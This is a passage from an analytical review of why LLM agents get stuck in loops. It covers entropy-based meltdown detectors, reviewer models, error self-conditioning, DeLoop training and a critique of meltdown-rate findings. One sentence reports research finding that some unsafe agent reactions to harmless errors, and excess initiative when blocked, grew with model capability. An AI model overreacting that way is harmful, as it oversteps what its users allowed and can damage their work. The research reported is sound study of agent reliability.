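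A fall in tool-call entropy can be a sign of trouble, as can the rise that marks the meltdown onset point, because a stuck agent may either repeat one action or switch between many without direction. The table applies two alarms to windows of five calls. One fires when entropy is above 1.711 bits, and the other when it is below 0.5 bits, a value chosen for illustration.

| Last five calls | Entropy (bits) | High alarm | Low alarm |
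|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy: list, read, read, write, run | 1.92 | False alarm | No flag |
| Healthy: read five different files | 0 | No flag | False alarm |
| Stuck: run the same test five times | 0 | Missed | Caught |
| Stuck: search, list, write, read, fetch, with no plan | 2.32 | Caught | Missed |

A one-sided threshold therefore misses one of the two kinds of failure, wherever it is set. Using both alarms catches both kinds, but also produces the false alarms of each. Comparing a run with healthy runs in the same harness, as Duan and colleagues do, is a better starting point than a fixed threshold in bits. A deviation that lasts many steps is stronger evidence of failure than a single odd window.

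Adding model uncertainty to a plain repetition rule doesn't always help. Yu and colleagues tried calling the language model when Jev reported low confidence, as well as when it repeated itself. On the household tasks, this raised requests by 73.5%, but the number of completed tasks stayed at 127 of 134.

### Review by a second model

Another model can read the record and judge whether the agent is making progress. Of these checks, only this one can recognise a reworded version of the same failed idea, or a series of varied calls with no plan behind it. It is also the most expensive, since every review is another model call.

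The main design in *The cognitive companion* has a reviewer read the agent's last three steps after every second step. The reviewer labels the agent as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, gives a one-sentence reason, and may add guidance to the agent's context. This added about 11% to the computing required and reduced repetition by 52 to 62% on tasks prone to loops. On more structured tasks, such as algorithms, the effect was neutral or harmful. Two very small models received the guidance, but their measured quality did not improve.

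The paper is presented as a feasibility study, and its experiments are small, with six reasoning steps per run and three runs per condition. The same model served as both agent and reviewer, so the reviewer may miss the same flaws in a plan that the agent missed.

Calling the reviewer only after a simple rule has fired takes less compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for agents that keep submitting answers. After three or more submissions in a row with no computation between them, a small model checks whether the answers all mean the same thing, and the harness ends the run if they do. *CANDID* also has a model check each suspected loop, but withholds the evidence that triggered the rule so that the model doesn't simply repeat the rule's verdict.

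### How often a flag is right

How much an operator should trust a flag depends on recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of runs that are stuck. The following figures are calculations rather than measurements. They apply the 70% and 5% from Vicentino's paper to 1,000 runs, assuming both rates are accurate.

If 10% of 1,000 runs are stuck, the detector flags 70 of the 100 stuck runs and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so 61% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are stuck, it flags 14 of the 20 stuck runs and 49 of the 980 healthy ones, so 22% of its flags are correct. In the second case, an operator who ended every flagged run would end more than three healthy runs for each stuck one.

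Having a second model check each flag would reduce false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones. If 2% of runs are stuck, the share of flags that are correct rises from 22% to 56%, while recall falls from 70% to 63%. Frequent checking increases false alarms. If a check with a 5% false-alarm rate runs 20 times during a run, and its errors are independent, 64% of healthy runs get at least one flag.

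A detector can also score well by recognising hard tasks and weak models instead of signs that a run is failing, because many failure predictors learn from collections that vary in both task difficulty and model ability. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) tested for this on public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that each model had attempted once. With issue difficulty and model ability accounted for, the predictors' gain from using the record of the run was statistically equivalent to zero.

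A fresh context might rescue a bad run but won't make a hard issue easier, so the choice of response depends on which problem the agent has. The right test is to compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes. There should be differences between runs for a detector to find, because *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* found in a pilot with repeated runs that the same model often solved an issue on some attempts and failed it on others.

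## Why does a stuck agent tend to stay stuck?

An agent that starts repeating a failed action often continues until the harness ends the run, even on a task that the same model solves on other attempts. One likely cause is the record of earlier steps, which includes each failed call and its error message. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so the model may copy the failed call even though the error message should help it choose something else.

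### How a recorded failure affects the next call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which of these influences is stronger in small models. The measure is the corrective gain, G, which compares how likely the model is to write a particular call before and after the harness records that the call failed:

G = log P(call | context before the attempt) − log P(call | context with the call and its error)

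The gain is positive if the record made a repeat less likely, as the harness's designers intended, and negative if it made a repeat more likely. For example, if the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the gain is −0.69. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A change of 1 nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

Gumaan also scored each call in a context where the tool gave a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the result into two parts:

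−G = effect of the wording + effect of the failure

The effect of the wording is the change in the log-probability of repeating the call when the harness records the call with the neutral reply. The effect of the failure is the further change when the error message replaces that reply. If error messages worked as intended, they would make the agent much less likely to repeat the call, so the effect of the failure would be large and negative.

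The study covers six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. In a simulated office with twelve tools, Gumaan took correct calls and broke each in a typical way, such as making a tool's name plural or writing a date in words where the tool expects digits. Every model therefore faced the same failed calls. Three of the models also attempted a second environment, where the "call" was a short Python program with one mistake and the error came from the real Python interpreter.

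The gain was negative for every model in both environments. In the office, it averaged −17.4 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token, so the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8 on average. The wording accounted for 83% of this effect. The error message, which should have discouraged a repeat, made one slightly more likely, perhaps because an explanation of the error names the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error message did discourage a repeat, but the wording had a far larger effect.

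The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its probability rose much less. Among the four calls Gumaan compared (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, exact repeats rose from 0% to 19% of cases. Nearly all came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 27 to 43% of cases. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the Llama model never repeated it. The shift in probability was universal, but it often wasn't large enough to change what the model would write.

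Better error messages made almost no difference, and a long one that named the right argument had about the same effect as a bare error category. Quoting the failed call in the error message, as Python often does, made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely. When the same call failed a second time, a repeat became another 3.3 nats more likely. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, which would help explain why the token-level entropy that Duan and colleagues tracked falls gradually before a loop.

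### Changes to the harness

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and taking up to six steps per task. The experiment used six versions of the harness, which differed in how they handled a failed call.

| After a failed call, the harness | Tasks solved (%) | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure (%) | Runs ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
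| Keeps the call and the error (standard) | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Also tells the model not to repeat it | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Keeps the call but bans its exact text | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Uses both the description and the ban | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33 | 80 | 67 |

The description names the tool and the kind of error, such as a badly formatted argument, but leaves out the call. In the earlier measurements, using this description removed 76% of the rise in log-probability. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the error.

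The harness enforces the ban as the model writes. When the model has written all but the last token of a failed call, the harness blocks that last token. It doesn't block the first token, which would be simpler, because the corrected call usually starts the same way and would be blocked too.

Telling the model not to repeat itself had no clear effect on repetition. The fall from 31% to 24% could easily be chance, and the log-probability of a repeat barely changed. The model did solve more tasks with the instruction, 14 compared with 10 without it. Gumaan has no explanation for this, and a difference of four tasks is little evidence to base one on.

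None of the changes that clearly reduced repetition led to more solved tasks. In one task, the agent had to convert a distance and save the result to a file. Under the standard harness, the agent made the same faulty call to write the file five times. The ban stopped the exact repeats, but the agent kept making the faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. With the description, it made the original faulty call five times again, even though that call was no longer in its context, so the task and the tool descriptions were enough to produce the mistake. About 18% of this model's actions were ordinary prose instead of calls, which no change to the record would fix.

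### Why deleting the failure made things worse

Deleting a failed attempt from the context can make an agent more likely to repeat it. Zhanfu Yang's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) recommends clearing the context before a retry, but in Gumaan's experiment, deleting failed attempts raised the rate of exact repeats from 31% to 80%. A failed call in the simulated office changes nothing, so deleting the attempt returns the agent to exactly the context that produced it. Under greedy decoding, an identical context always produces an identical action.

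The 80% is about as high as the figure can go. If a run has one successful step and then five identical failures, the first failure isn't a repeat, so four of the five count as repeats. The agent solved 33% of the tasks and the remaining 67% of runs ended in a loop, which is also consistent with an agent that can't escape a loop once it enters one.

Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it, and that the difference must be something other than the failed call itself. The first claim has much stronger support than the second. For this agent's own mistakes, keeping the failed call in the record, as is standard, led to far fewer repeats than deleting it.

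This seems to contradict the negative corrective gain, but the two experiments used different kinds of mistake. The models wouldn't have written the failed calls in the first experiment under greedy decoding, so the probability of those calls could rise a lot. When an agent makes its own mistake, the wrong call was already its most probable one. If a call has a probability of 50%, that probability can at most double, which is a change of 0.69 nats, far less than 17. Any addition to the context, even the failed call with its error, may then be enough to make the model do something else.

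Random sampling weakens the argument against deletion, because the model can produce a different call from the same context. How much this helps depends on how likely the model is to repeat the wrong call. If that probability is 80%, the chance of five repeats in a row is 33%, compared with 0.2% if it is 30%.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

Gumaan's results don't settle this. Within each family, the larger model's gain was less negative, mainly because it copied less. A straight line fitted to the six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan presents the line only to warn against relying on it.

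Chen and colleagues provide a partial check, using Qwen3-8B with random sampling. They took 150 points at which the agent had repeated a completed call, varied how the context recorded that call, and sampled 16 next actions from each version. The agent repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record in place and 43.3% of the time with the record deleted. At another 300 points, chosen without regard to whether the next step was a repeat, deleting the record of the latest call raised the repeat rate from 3.3% to 48.8%.

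So deletion can backfire in a larger model and without greedy decoding. But the calls in this test had been completed and had not necessarily failed, so an agent without the record often had a good reason to repeat them.

The same test gives no sign that the exact wording of the record causes repeats at this size. Replacing the record with a one-line statement of the action and its result gave 17.6% repeats, slightly more than the original. Giving only the returned value, without mentioning that the agent had made a call, gave 18.9%. If copying were the main problem, both versions should have reduced repeats.

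Having the record isn't enough to prevent loops, though. Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs even with its full history, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a recent commercial model, looped in 34%. Making Qwen3-8B's choices more random throughout the run didn't help. With older steps summarised, it looped in 63.3% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 57.3% under greedy decoding.

### Learning from its own errors

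A model's past mistakes can also affect later steps that call for a different answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task. The model received a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn was equally hard.

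Accuracy still declined over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the length of the context did some harm. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Copying a particular string can't fully explain the effect, because each turn required a new total.

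Planted errors in the history reduced the accuracy of even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly, while removing the earlier turns reduced the effect of the errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and their reasoning worked out each turn afresh without referring to earlier answers. Most agents can't start afresh each turn, because they need the results of earlier steps. The two Qwen3 models in the meltdown study may also have lacked this protection, because Khanal and colleagues ran them with extended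 reasoning turned off.

These are 2025 results on older models, and keeping a running total is very different from agent work. Earlier mistakes in a running total carry no useful information, so removing them loses little, but an agent's failed attempts may show which approaches don't work.

### Training agents not to repeat themselves

If the tendency to repeat lies in the model, training may reduce it more than changes to the context do. DeLoop, a method from Chen and colleagues, builds training pairs from an agent's own loops. It pairs each repeated call that returned the same result with the agent's first later action that was different and not itself a loop. Training then makes the later action more likely than the repeat, given the context just before the repeat. This doesn't require a label for whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the training pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed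 runs.

The table shows results on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks. Older steps were summarised, and each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Model | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 45.1 → 52.3 | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 37.7 → 44.8 | 13.5 → 8.8 |

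Removing nearly all the loops hardly changed the number of tasks the smallest model solved, so its loops were probably more a symptom of its inability to work out what to do than the cause of its failures. The solve rates of the two larger models each rose by about 7 percentage points, which suggests that they could use some of the saved steps productively.

Chen and colleagues found support for this when they returned Qwen3-8B to 250 points where an agent had looped. Training reduced immediate repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but didn't make the agent more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop. Instead, it raised the rate of submitting a final answer from 3.6% to 24.0%. Having fewer chances to loop in shorter runs can't fully explain the decline in looping, because the share of steps that were loops also fell, from 24.9% to 2.5%.

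Harness measures had less effect on the untrained model. A blocker refused each repeated call and returned the earlier result, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. Training reduced that share to 13.6%. Reminding the agent when it got stuck barely changed the loop rate, much like Gumaan's instruction. Ending the run when the agent got stuck reduced the share of solved tasks from 25.1% to 21.7%, so some of the stuck agents would have recovered.

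A version of DeLoop trained on pairs from several environments cut the loop rate in a web research benchmark from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the share of runs with loops fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

### Do long tasks fail faster than independent errors predict?

Khanal and colleagues believe that overall success rates reflect the persistence of errors. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing T steps without an error is (1 − ε)ᵀ, so doubling a task's length squares its success rate. Mistral Nemo solved 53.5% of the short tasks, which predicts 28.6% for tasks twice as long, but it solved 12.1% of the medium tasks. They take such gaps as evidence that errors are positively correlated, since an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist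 in it.

The paper gives only two examples, the other being Qwen3 30B on long tasks. Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives a different overall result. The predictions below use the paper's assumption that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks are four times as long.

| Model | Medium: predicted (%) | Medium: observed (%) | Long: predicted (%) | Long: observed (%) |
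|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.2 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.1 | 89.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.3 | 59.6 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 54.3 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8 | 44.4 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.5 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.6 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
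| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one of them by only 0.2 points. On long tasks, eight did better than predicted, including Mistral Nemo. If errors compounded faster than independent errors would, the shortfall should grow with task length, but it mostly disappears on long tasks.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the longer tasks also differ in kind. Removing redundant database queries from a web application takes different steps from correcting a single index. Mistral Nemo may have done badly on medium tasks simply because their individual steps were too hard for it. The lengths also don't reliably double, because the tasks are grouped by human time, which is a poor guide to the number of calls.

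Correlated errors wouldn't produce the claimed effect anyway. Suppose a task has two steps and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, 81% of runs are error-free, compared with 90% if they always occur together. With the error rate fixed, positive correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs. The paper's appendix derives a bound in which correlation lowers the chance of an error-free run, but for two steps, at least, positive correlation raises it.

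Staying stuck after the first error can't reduce success below the independent prediction either, because that prediction already counts every run with an error as a failure. It only prevents recoveries that would have raised success above the prediction. Success can fall below the prediction only if errors become more common in runs that have been error-free so far, for instance because the steps get harder or the context gets longer.

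Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but a harder first subtask on the longer tasks would explain it just as well. Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment is a better test of whether errors cause more errors, because every turn is equally hard and the researchers controlled how many mistakes came before it.

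## Why can high meltdown rates go with good results?

On the longest tasks Khanal and colleagues tested, which take a person two hours or more, the two models flagged most often for meltdowns also had the best partial-credit scores. The detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. Seven of the other eight models had a meltdown rate of 0%, including the three with the worst scores. If a stuck agent tends to stay stuck, models that melt down more often should do worse. The paper calls this result the "MOP paradox", after the meltdown onset point.

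The table shows the share of plain-loop runs that were flagged, grouped by how long the tasks take a person. The last two columns show results on the longest tasks.

| Model | Up to 5 min (%) | 5–30 min (%) | 30–120 min (%) | Over 2 hours (%) | Partial credit, over 2 hours | Passed, over 2 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 0.89 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 0.87 | 82 |
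| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 81 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 69 |
| Mistral 24B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 52 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 31 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 6 |

Each rate covers about 297 runs (99 tasks with three attempts each), so DeepSeek V3 had about 56 flagged runs on the longest tasks, MiniMax M2.5 about 39 and Kimi K2.5 about 12.

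The link between high meltdown rates and good results comes largely from the two top-scoring models on one group of tasks. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as those two with far fewer meltdown flags. GLM-4.5 Air came fourth with a meltdown rate of 0%, but Llama 3.1 8B had the same rate and completed almost nothing. The rates also don't rise steadily with task length, since DeepSeek V3's fell from 10% to 5% between the second group of tasks and the third.

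### The explanation from ambition

Khanal and colleagues suggest that capable models try ambitious strategies with many steps. These strategies usually work, which gives the models their high scores. Sometimes, though, the agent follows a dead end or keeps calling one tool with small changes, and the detector flags the run. Weaker models follow shallow routines that fail to complete the task without producing a spike in entropy. On this account, a flag marks an "ambition mismatch", where a strong model has attempted more than it can do reliably.

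This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure ambition. It doesn't report how many strategies an agent tried or how many dead ends it entered, and the only sign that DeepSeek V3 was more ambitious than Qwen3 32B is the flag rate that ambition is supposed to explain. The description of weaker models is also too harsh. Mistral 24B passed 61% of its runs on the longest tasks and Qwen3 32B passed 52%, both with a flag rate of 0%. Repeated calls to one tool also lower tool-call entropy, as explained earlier.

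Another result in the paper seems to support the same explanation. Khanal and colleagues divide the variance of a model's results on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter groups. The ratio is between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four best models and at most 1.26 for the rest. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that a model has found strategies that can complete long tasks.

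Most of this follows from the pass rates alone. A pass-or-fail result with a pass rate of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of its shorter runs and 83.2% of its longer ones, which gives variances of 0.063 and 0.140 and a ratio of 2.2. The paper reports 2.49. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.31, and the paper reports 0.26. The ratio is therefore little evidence about strategy beyond the pass rates themselves.

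Jha and colleagues, who use "meltdown" for unsafe reactions to harmless errors, found that some of these reactions became more common as models got larger and more capable. More reasoning effort didn't reduce them. Stronger models may take more initiative when something blocks them, but an agent can take too much initiative without becoming incoherent, so this finding is only weak support.

### Good work with many tools

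A simpler explanation is that the detector picks up varied tool use, which is common in good work. It flags a run when five calls include at least four different tools and entropy has risen.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two agents, run in the same harness, that had to fix a function in the Django web framework that lost precision on decimal numbers. The fix takes a one-line change. The agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 37 steps, in which it browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks. The GPT-4 agent took 36 steps. It found the right file but edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. With the tools that Khanal and colleagues provided, the first agent would have moved between listing, reading, writing and running, while the second would mostly have been writing. The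 detector would therefore be more likely to flag the first run, even though it succeeded.

That comparison comes from 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 software issues. Agents that read more before their first edit resolved more issues (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on checks (0.50). There were exceptions, including one agent that resolved 78% of the issues with almost no checking.

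Varied tool use may even help cause good results. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model that learned to direct other agents and tools, with and without a reward for using a variety of them. Without the reward, the number of different tools per run dropped quickly and accuracy levelled off early. With the reward, accuracy improved more steadily and ended higher. This was a training experiment with a different kind of agent, so it's suggestive at most.

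A run can have high entropy even when nothing is wrong. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* reports six runs in which agents planned a course of study. All six succeeded, and each had a tool entropy of 2.0 bits, above the 1.711 threshold. However, all six followed the same five-step routine, so they count as one example. The detector also would not flag a run that short.

This explanation covers how a strong model can collect flags, but not why Kimi K2.5 collected so few. On the software tasks in the two longer groups, Kimi K2.5 passed 82.3% of its runs, GLM-4.5 Air 77.3% and DeepSeek V3 74.7%, so the tasks evidently don't require the mix of tools that triggers the detector. It seems more likely that models of similar ability have different working styles, and that DeepSeek V3's style happens to trigger the detector.

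### Longer runs

A model that makes more calls also gives the detector more chances to flag it. Suppose the detector checks the last five calls after every call from the tenth onwards, and each of these windows has an independent 2% chance of triggering a flag. A run of 15 calls has six windows and an 11% chance of being flagged, while a run of 30 calls has 21 windows and a 35% chance, even though the agent is behaving no worse.

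Khanal and colleagues don't report how many calls each model made, but Mehtiyev and Assunção compared successful and unsuccessful agents on the same issues, using the 416 that some agents resolved and others didn't. The successful agents took 44.0 steps on average and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. If the ten models in the meltdown study behaved similarly, the stronger ones would have had more chances to be flagged.

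But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared each agent's own runs, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that failed runs were longer, by about 20 steps, for OpenHands and another harness, SWE-agent, on a smaller set of issues. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the reversal to difficulty, because hard issues take every agent more steps and each agent also fails more of them.

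Khanal and colleagues gave all their models the same tasks, so comparing agents on the same issue is closer to what they did. That comparison favours this explanation, but the difference was only about 11%, which is too small to raise a flag rate from 0% to 19%. Run length could explain the paradox only if the weak models' runs were much shorter than the strong models'.

### Runs that ended early

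The runs may well have been much shorter, because the loop breaker and the harness's other limits cut off agents that had got stuck. The detector can't flag a meltdown before the tenth call, so any run cut off before then would not have counted as one.

GLM-4.5 Air may be an example of this. On the longest tasks, 25% of its runs ended before it completed the first subtask, compared with 11% for DeepSeek V3. If many of those runs ended within nine calls, that would help explain why GLM-4.5 Air had no flags on the longest tasks but some on all the shorter ones. The paper doesn't report how long these runs lasted or what ended them.

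A meltdown rate of 0% is not evidence that a model stayed coherent. Llama 3.1 8B failed 94% of its runs on the longest tasks, and Qwen3 30B failed 69%. Across all ten models, 47% of runs on these tasks failed, but the detector flagged less than 4% of the runs. Even if every flagged run had failed, the detector would have flagged at most about 8% of the failures.

Early endings seem to best explain the zeros at the bottom of the table, while working style seems to best explain the differences at the top. Ambition may also play a part, but the published figures can be explained without it.

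### Comparing models and comparing runs

All of this concerns differences between models, but an operator usually has one model and wants to know whether a run the detector flags is more likely to fail than that model's other runs. A correlation between models doesn't show this, because the correlation across a single model's runs may have the opposite sign. In this invented example, each model makes 100 attempts, and the cells show the number of runs that passed.

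| | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 12 of 20 (60%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Weak model | 0 of 2 (0%) | 10 of 98 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both together | 12 of 22 (55%) | 78 of 178 (44%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

The model with more flagged runs does far better overall, but within each model, flagged runs do worse than unflagged ones. Pooling the models' runs hides this because most of the flagged runs come from the stronger model.

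Khanal and colleagues don't report how flagged and unflagged runs of the same model turned out. Studies that do compare runs use other kinds of entropy, and their results disagree. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) measures how uncertain teams of agents were about their tool calls on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. This entropy started at about 0.029 in the 303 correct runs. In the 3,389 wrong runs, it started at about 0.057 and stayed high. The wrong runs also tended to take more steps. Harder questions could have caused both the uncertainty and the wrong answers.

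*AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a less clear pattern for token-level entropy, which often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long runs with wrong answers had low entropy throughout, so a model can stay confident for a long time while being wrong.

The best comparison is between runs of the same model on the same task, which Lee (2026) set out to make in *Capable but Unreliable*. Lee argues that successful runs of a task share a core set of tool calls, and that an agent's chance of success depends on how closely it keeps to that set. If this is right, the number of different tools an agent uses matters less than whether the task needs them. The detector could flag an agent for using four tools that all belong to the usual solution, and miss one that fails using two tools that don't.

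### How well did the flagged runs do?

The published averages put some limits on how badly the flagged runs can have gone. The figures below are calculated from those averages, not measured.

On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.87 in partial credit, and 19% of its runs were flagged. If u is the average score of its unflagged runs and f that of its flagged runs, then

0.87 = 0.81u + 0.19f

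The value of f is lowest if every unflagged run was perfect. Then u is 1 and f is 0.06 / 0.19, or about 0.32, so even then the flagged runs completed about a third of the weighted work (rounding in the published figures could lower this to 0.27). If the unflagged runs scored 0.96, DeepSeek V3's average on the shortest tasks, the flagged ones averaged 0.49. For MiniMax M2.5, the lowest possible f is only 0.15, because a smaller share of flagged runs would have to account for all of its lost credit.

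The paper reports two complete-pass rates for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks, 79.8% and 82%. The 79.8% rate appears to count one attempt per task, because each group had 99 tasks and every rate published alongside it is a whole number of 99ths. The 82% rate appears to average all three attempts, which would make it the better match for a flag rate that also covers all three. The table uses both.

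| Unflagged runs that passed, assumed (%) | Flagged runs that passed, if 79.8% passed overall (%) | Flagged runs that passed, if 82% passed overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 24 | 35 |
| 90 | 36 | 48 |
| 85 | 58 | 69 |
| 80 | 79 | 91 |

DeepSeek V3 passed 93% of its runs on the shortest tasks. Its unflagged runs probably did no better than that on tasks that take a person over two hours, so 24% to 35% is a cautious estimate of the flagged runs' pass rate on those tasks. The true rate may be much higher, and the averages don't rule out that flagged runs passed more often than unflagged ones.

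The results for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes support a firmer conclusion, because it needs no assumption about the unflagged runs. The detector flagged 10% of DeepSeek V3's runs on these tasks, but only 6% of all its runs on them failed. Even if every failed run was flagged, at least four in ten flagged runs must have passed. The other published pass rate, 92.9%, lowers that minimum to about three in ten, and rounding could lower it to a quarter. In the flagged runs that passed, the agent either recovered or was never in trouble.

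### What to do with a flag

A meltdown flag alone doesn't justify ending a run. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, at least a quarter of DeepSeek V3's flagged runs ended in a complete pass. Stopping at every flag would have cut those runs short, except any in which the work was already finished.

Khanal and colleagues also advise against abandoning flagged runs, and recommend a fresh context instead. Their reason is that models with high flag rates tend to have high scores, but that doesn't support the advice. In the invented example, the strong model had more flags, yet its flagged runs failed almost three times as often as its other runs. The arithmetic for DeepSeek V3 is a better reason, though it applies to only one model.

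A flagged run still deserves a closer look if unflagged runs pass 93% of the time and flagged ones 35%. In a software task, the operator could run the tests and see whether the agent has completed anything since the last check. A run that has just finished a subtask should probably continue, whatever its entropy.

Each task was attempted three times, so the data should include tasks where the same model was flagged on one attempt and not on another, which would allow a proper comparison of flagged and unflagged runs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents often fail tasks they are able to solve, so many tasks should also have both a pass and a failure. The comparison would have to start from the same point in each run, because a run must last ten calls before the detector can flag it. Otherwise, the unflagged group would include runs that had already finished or broken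 down by then.

However, the paper gives no address for the run logs it promises, and web searches in October 2026 didn't find them. Without the logs, other researchers can't check what happened after each flag or how many runs the loop breaker ended.

No one seems to have published the same measurement for newer models either. Khanal and colleagues describe DeepSeek V3, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 as a frontier cluster, but the ten models they tested were all open, and newer systems have since overtaken them all. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closest, since it covers proprietary models as well as open ones. It reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Larger open models tended to be more reliable per step, but the correlation with the logarithm of model size was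 only 0.36, and the proprietary models did about as well as the best open ones. These results measure the accuracy of steps, not the mix of tools, so they can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still be flagged most often.

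## Does clearing the context rescue a failing run?

Khanal and colleagues recommend that after a meltdown, the agent continue from the last verified checkpoint in a fresh context. They expect this to preserve the finished work and break the pattern the agent is stuck in, but they leave building and evaluating such resets to future work. They predict that resets would recover "substantial value" for the strongest models. Their only supporting figure is DeepSeek V3's 19% meltdown rate on the longest tasks, which measures how often a reset would happen but not how much it would recover.

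The advice also requires verified checkpoints, which the study's harness did not have. A checkpoint is verified only if a person or program has confirmed during the run that the work so far is correct. The study's scoring programs checked the files only after each run had ended.

Khanal and colleagues also suggest splitting a long task into short ones and restarting the agent with a fresh context at each boundary. They say this would raise success on long tasks towards the rate on short ones. For DeepSeek V3, that would be a gain of 13.1 percentage points, from 79.8% to 92.9%. But a long task succeeds only if every piece does. If each piece succeeds 92.9% of the time, a task split into three succeeds about 80% of the time and one split into four about 75%, so splitting a task into three already removes almost all of the gain.

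If a check caught each failed piece and the agent could retry it once, all four pieces would succeed 98% of the time, assuming retries are independent. Most of that improvement comes from the check and the retry, and it's unclear how much the fresh context would add.

### Notes as the link between contexts

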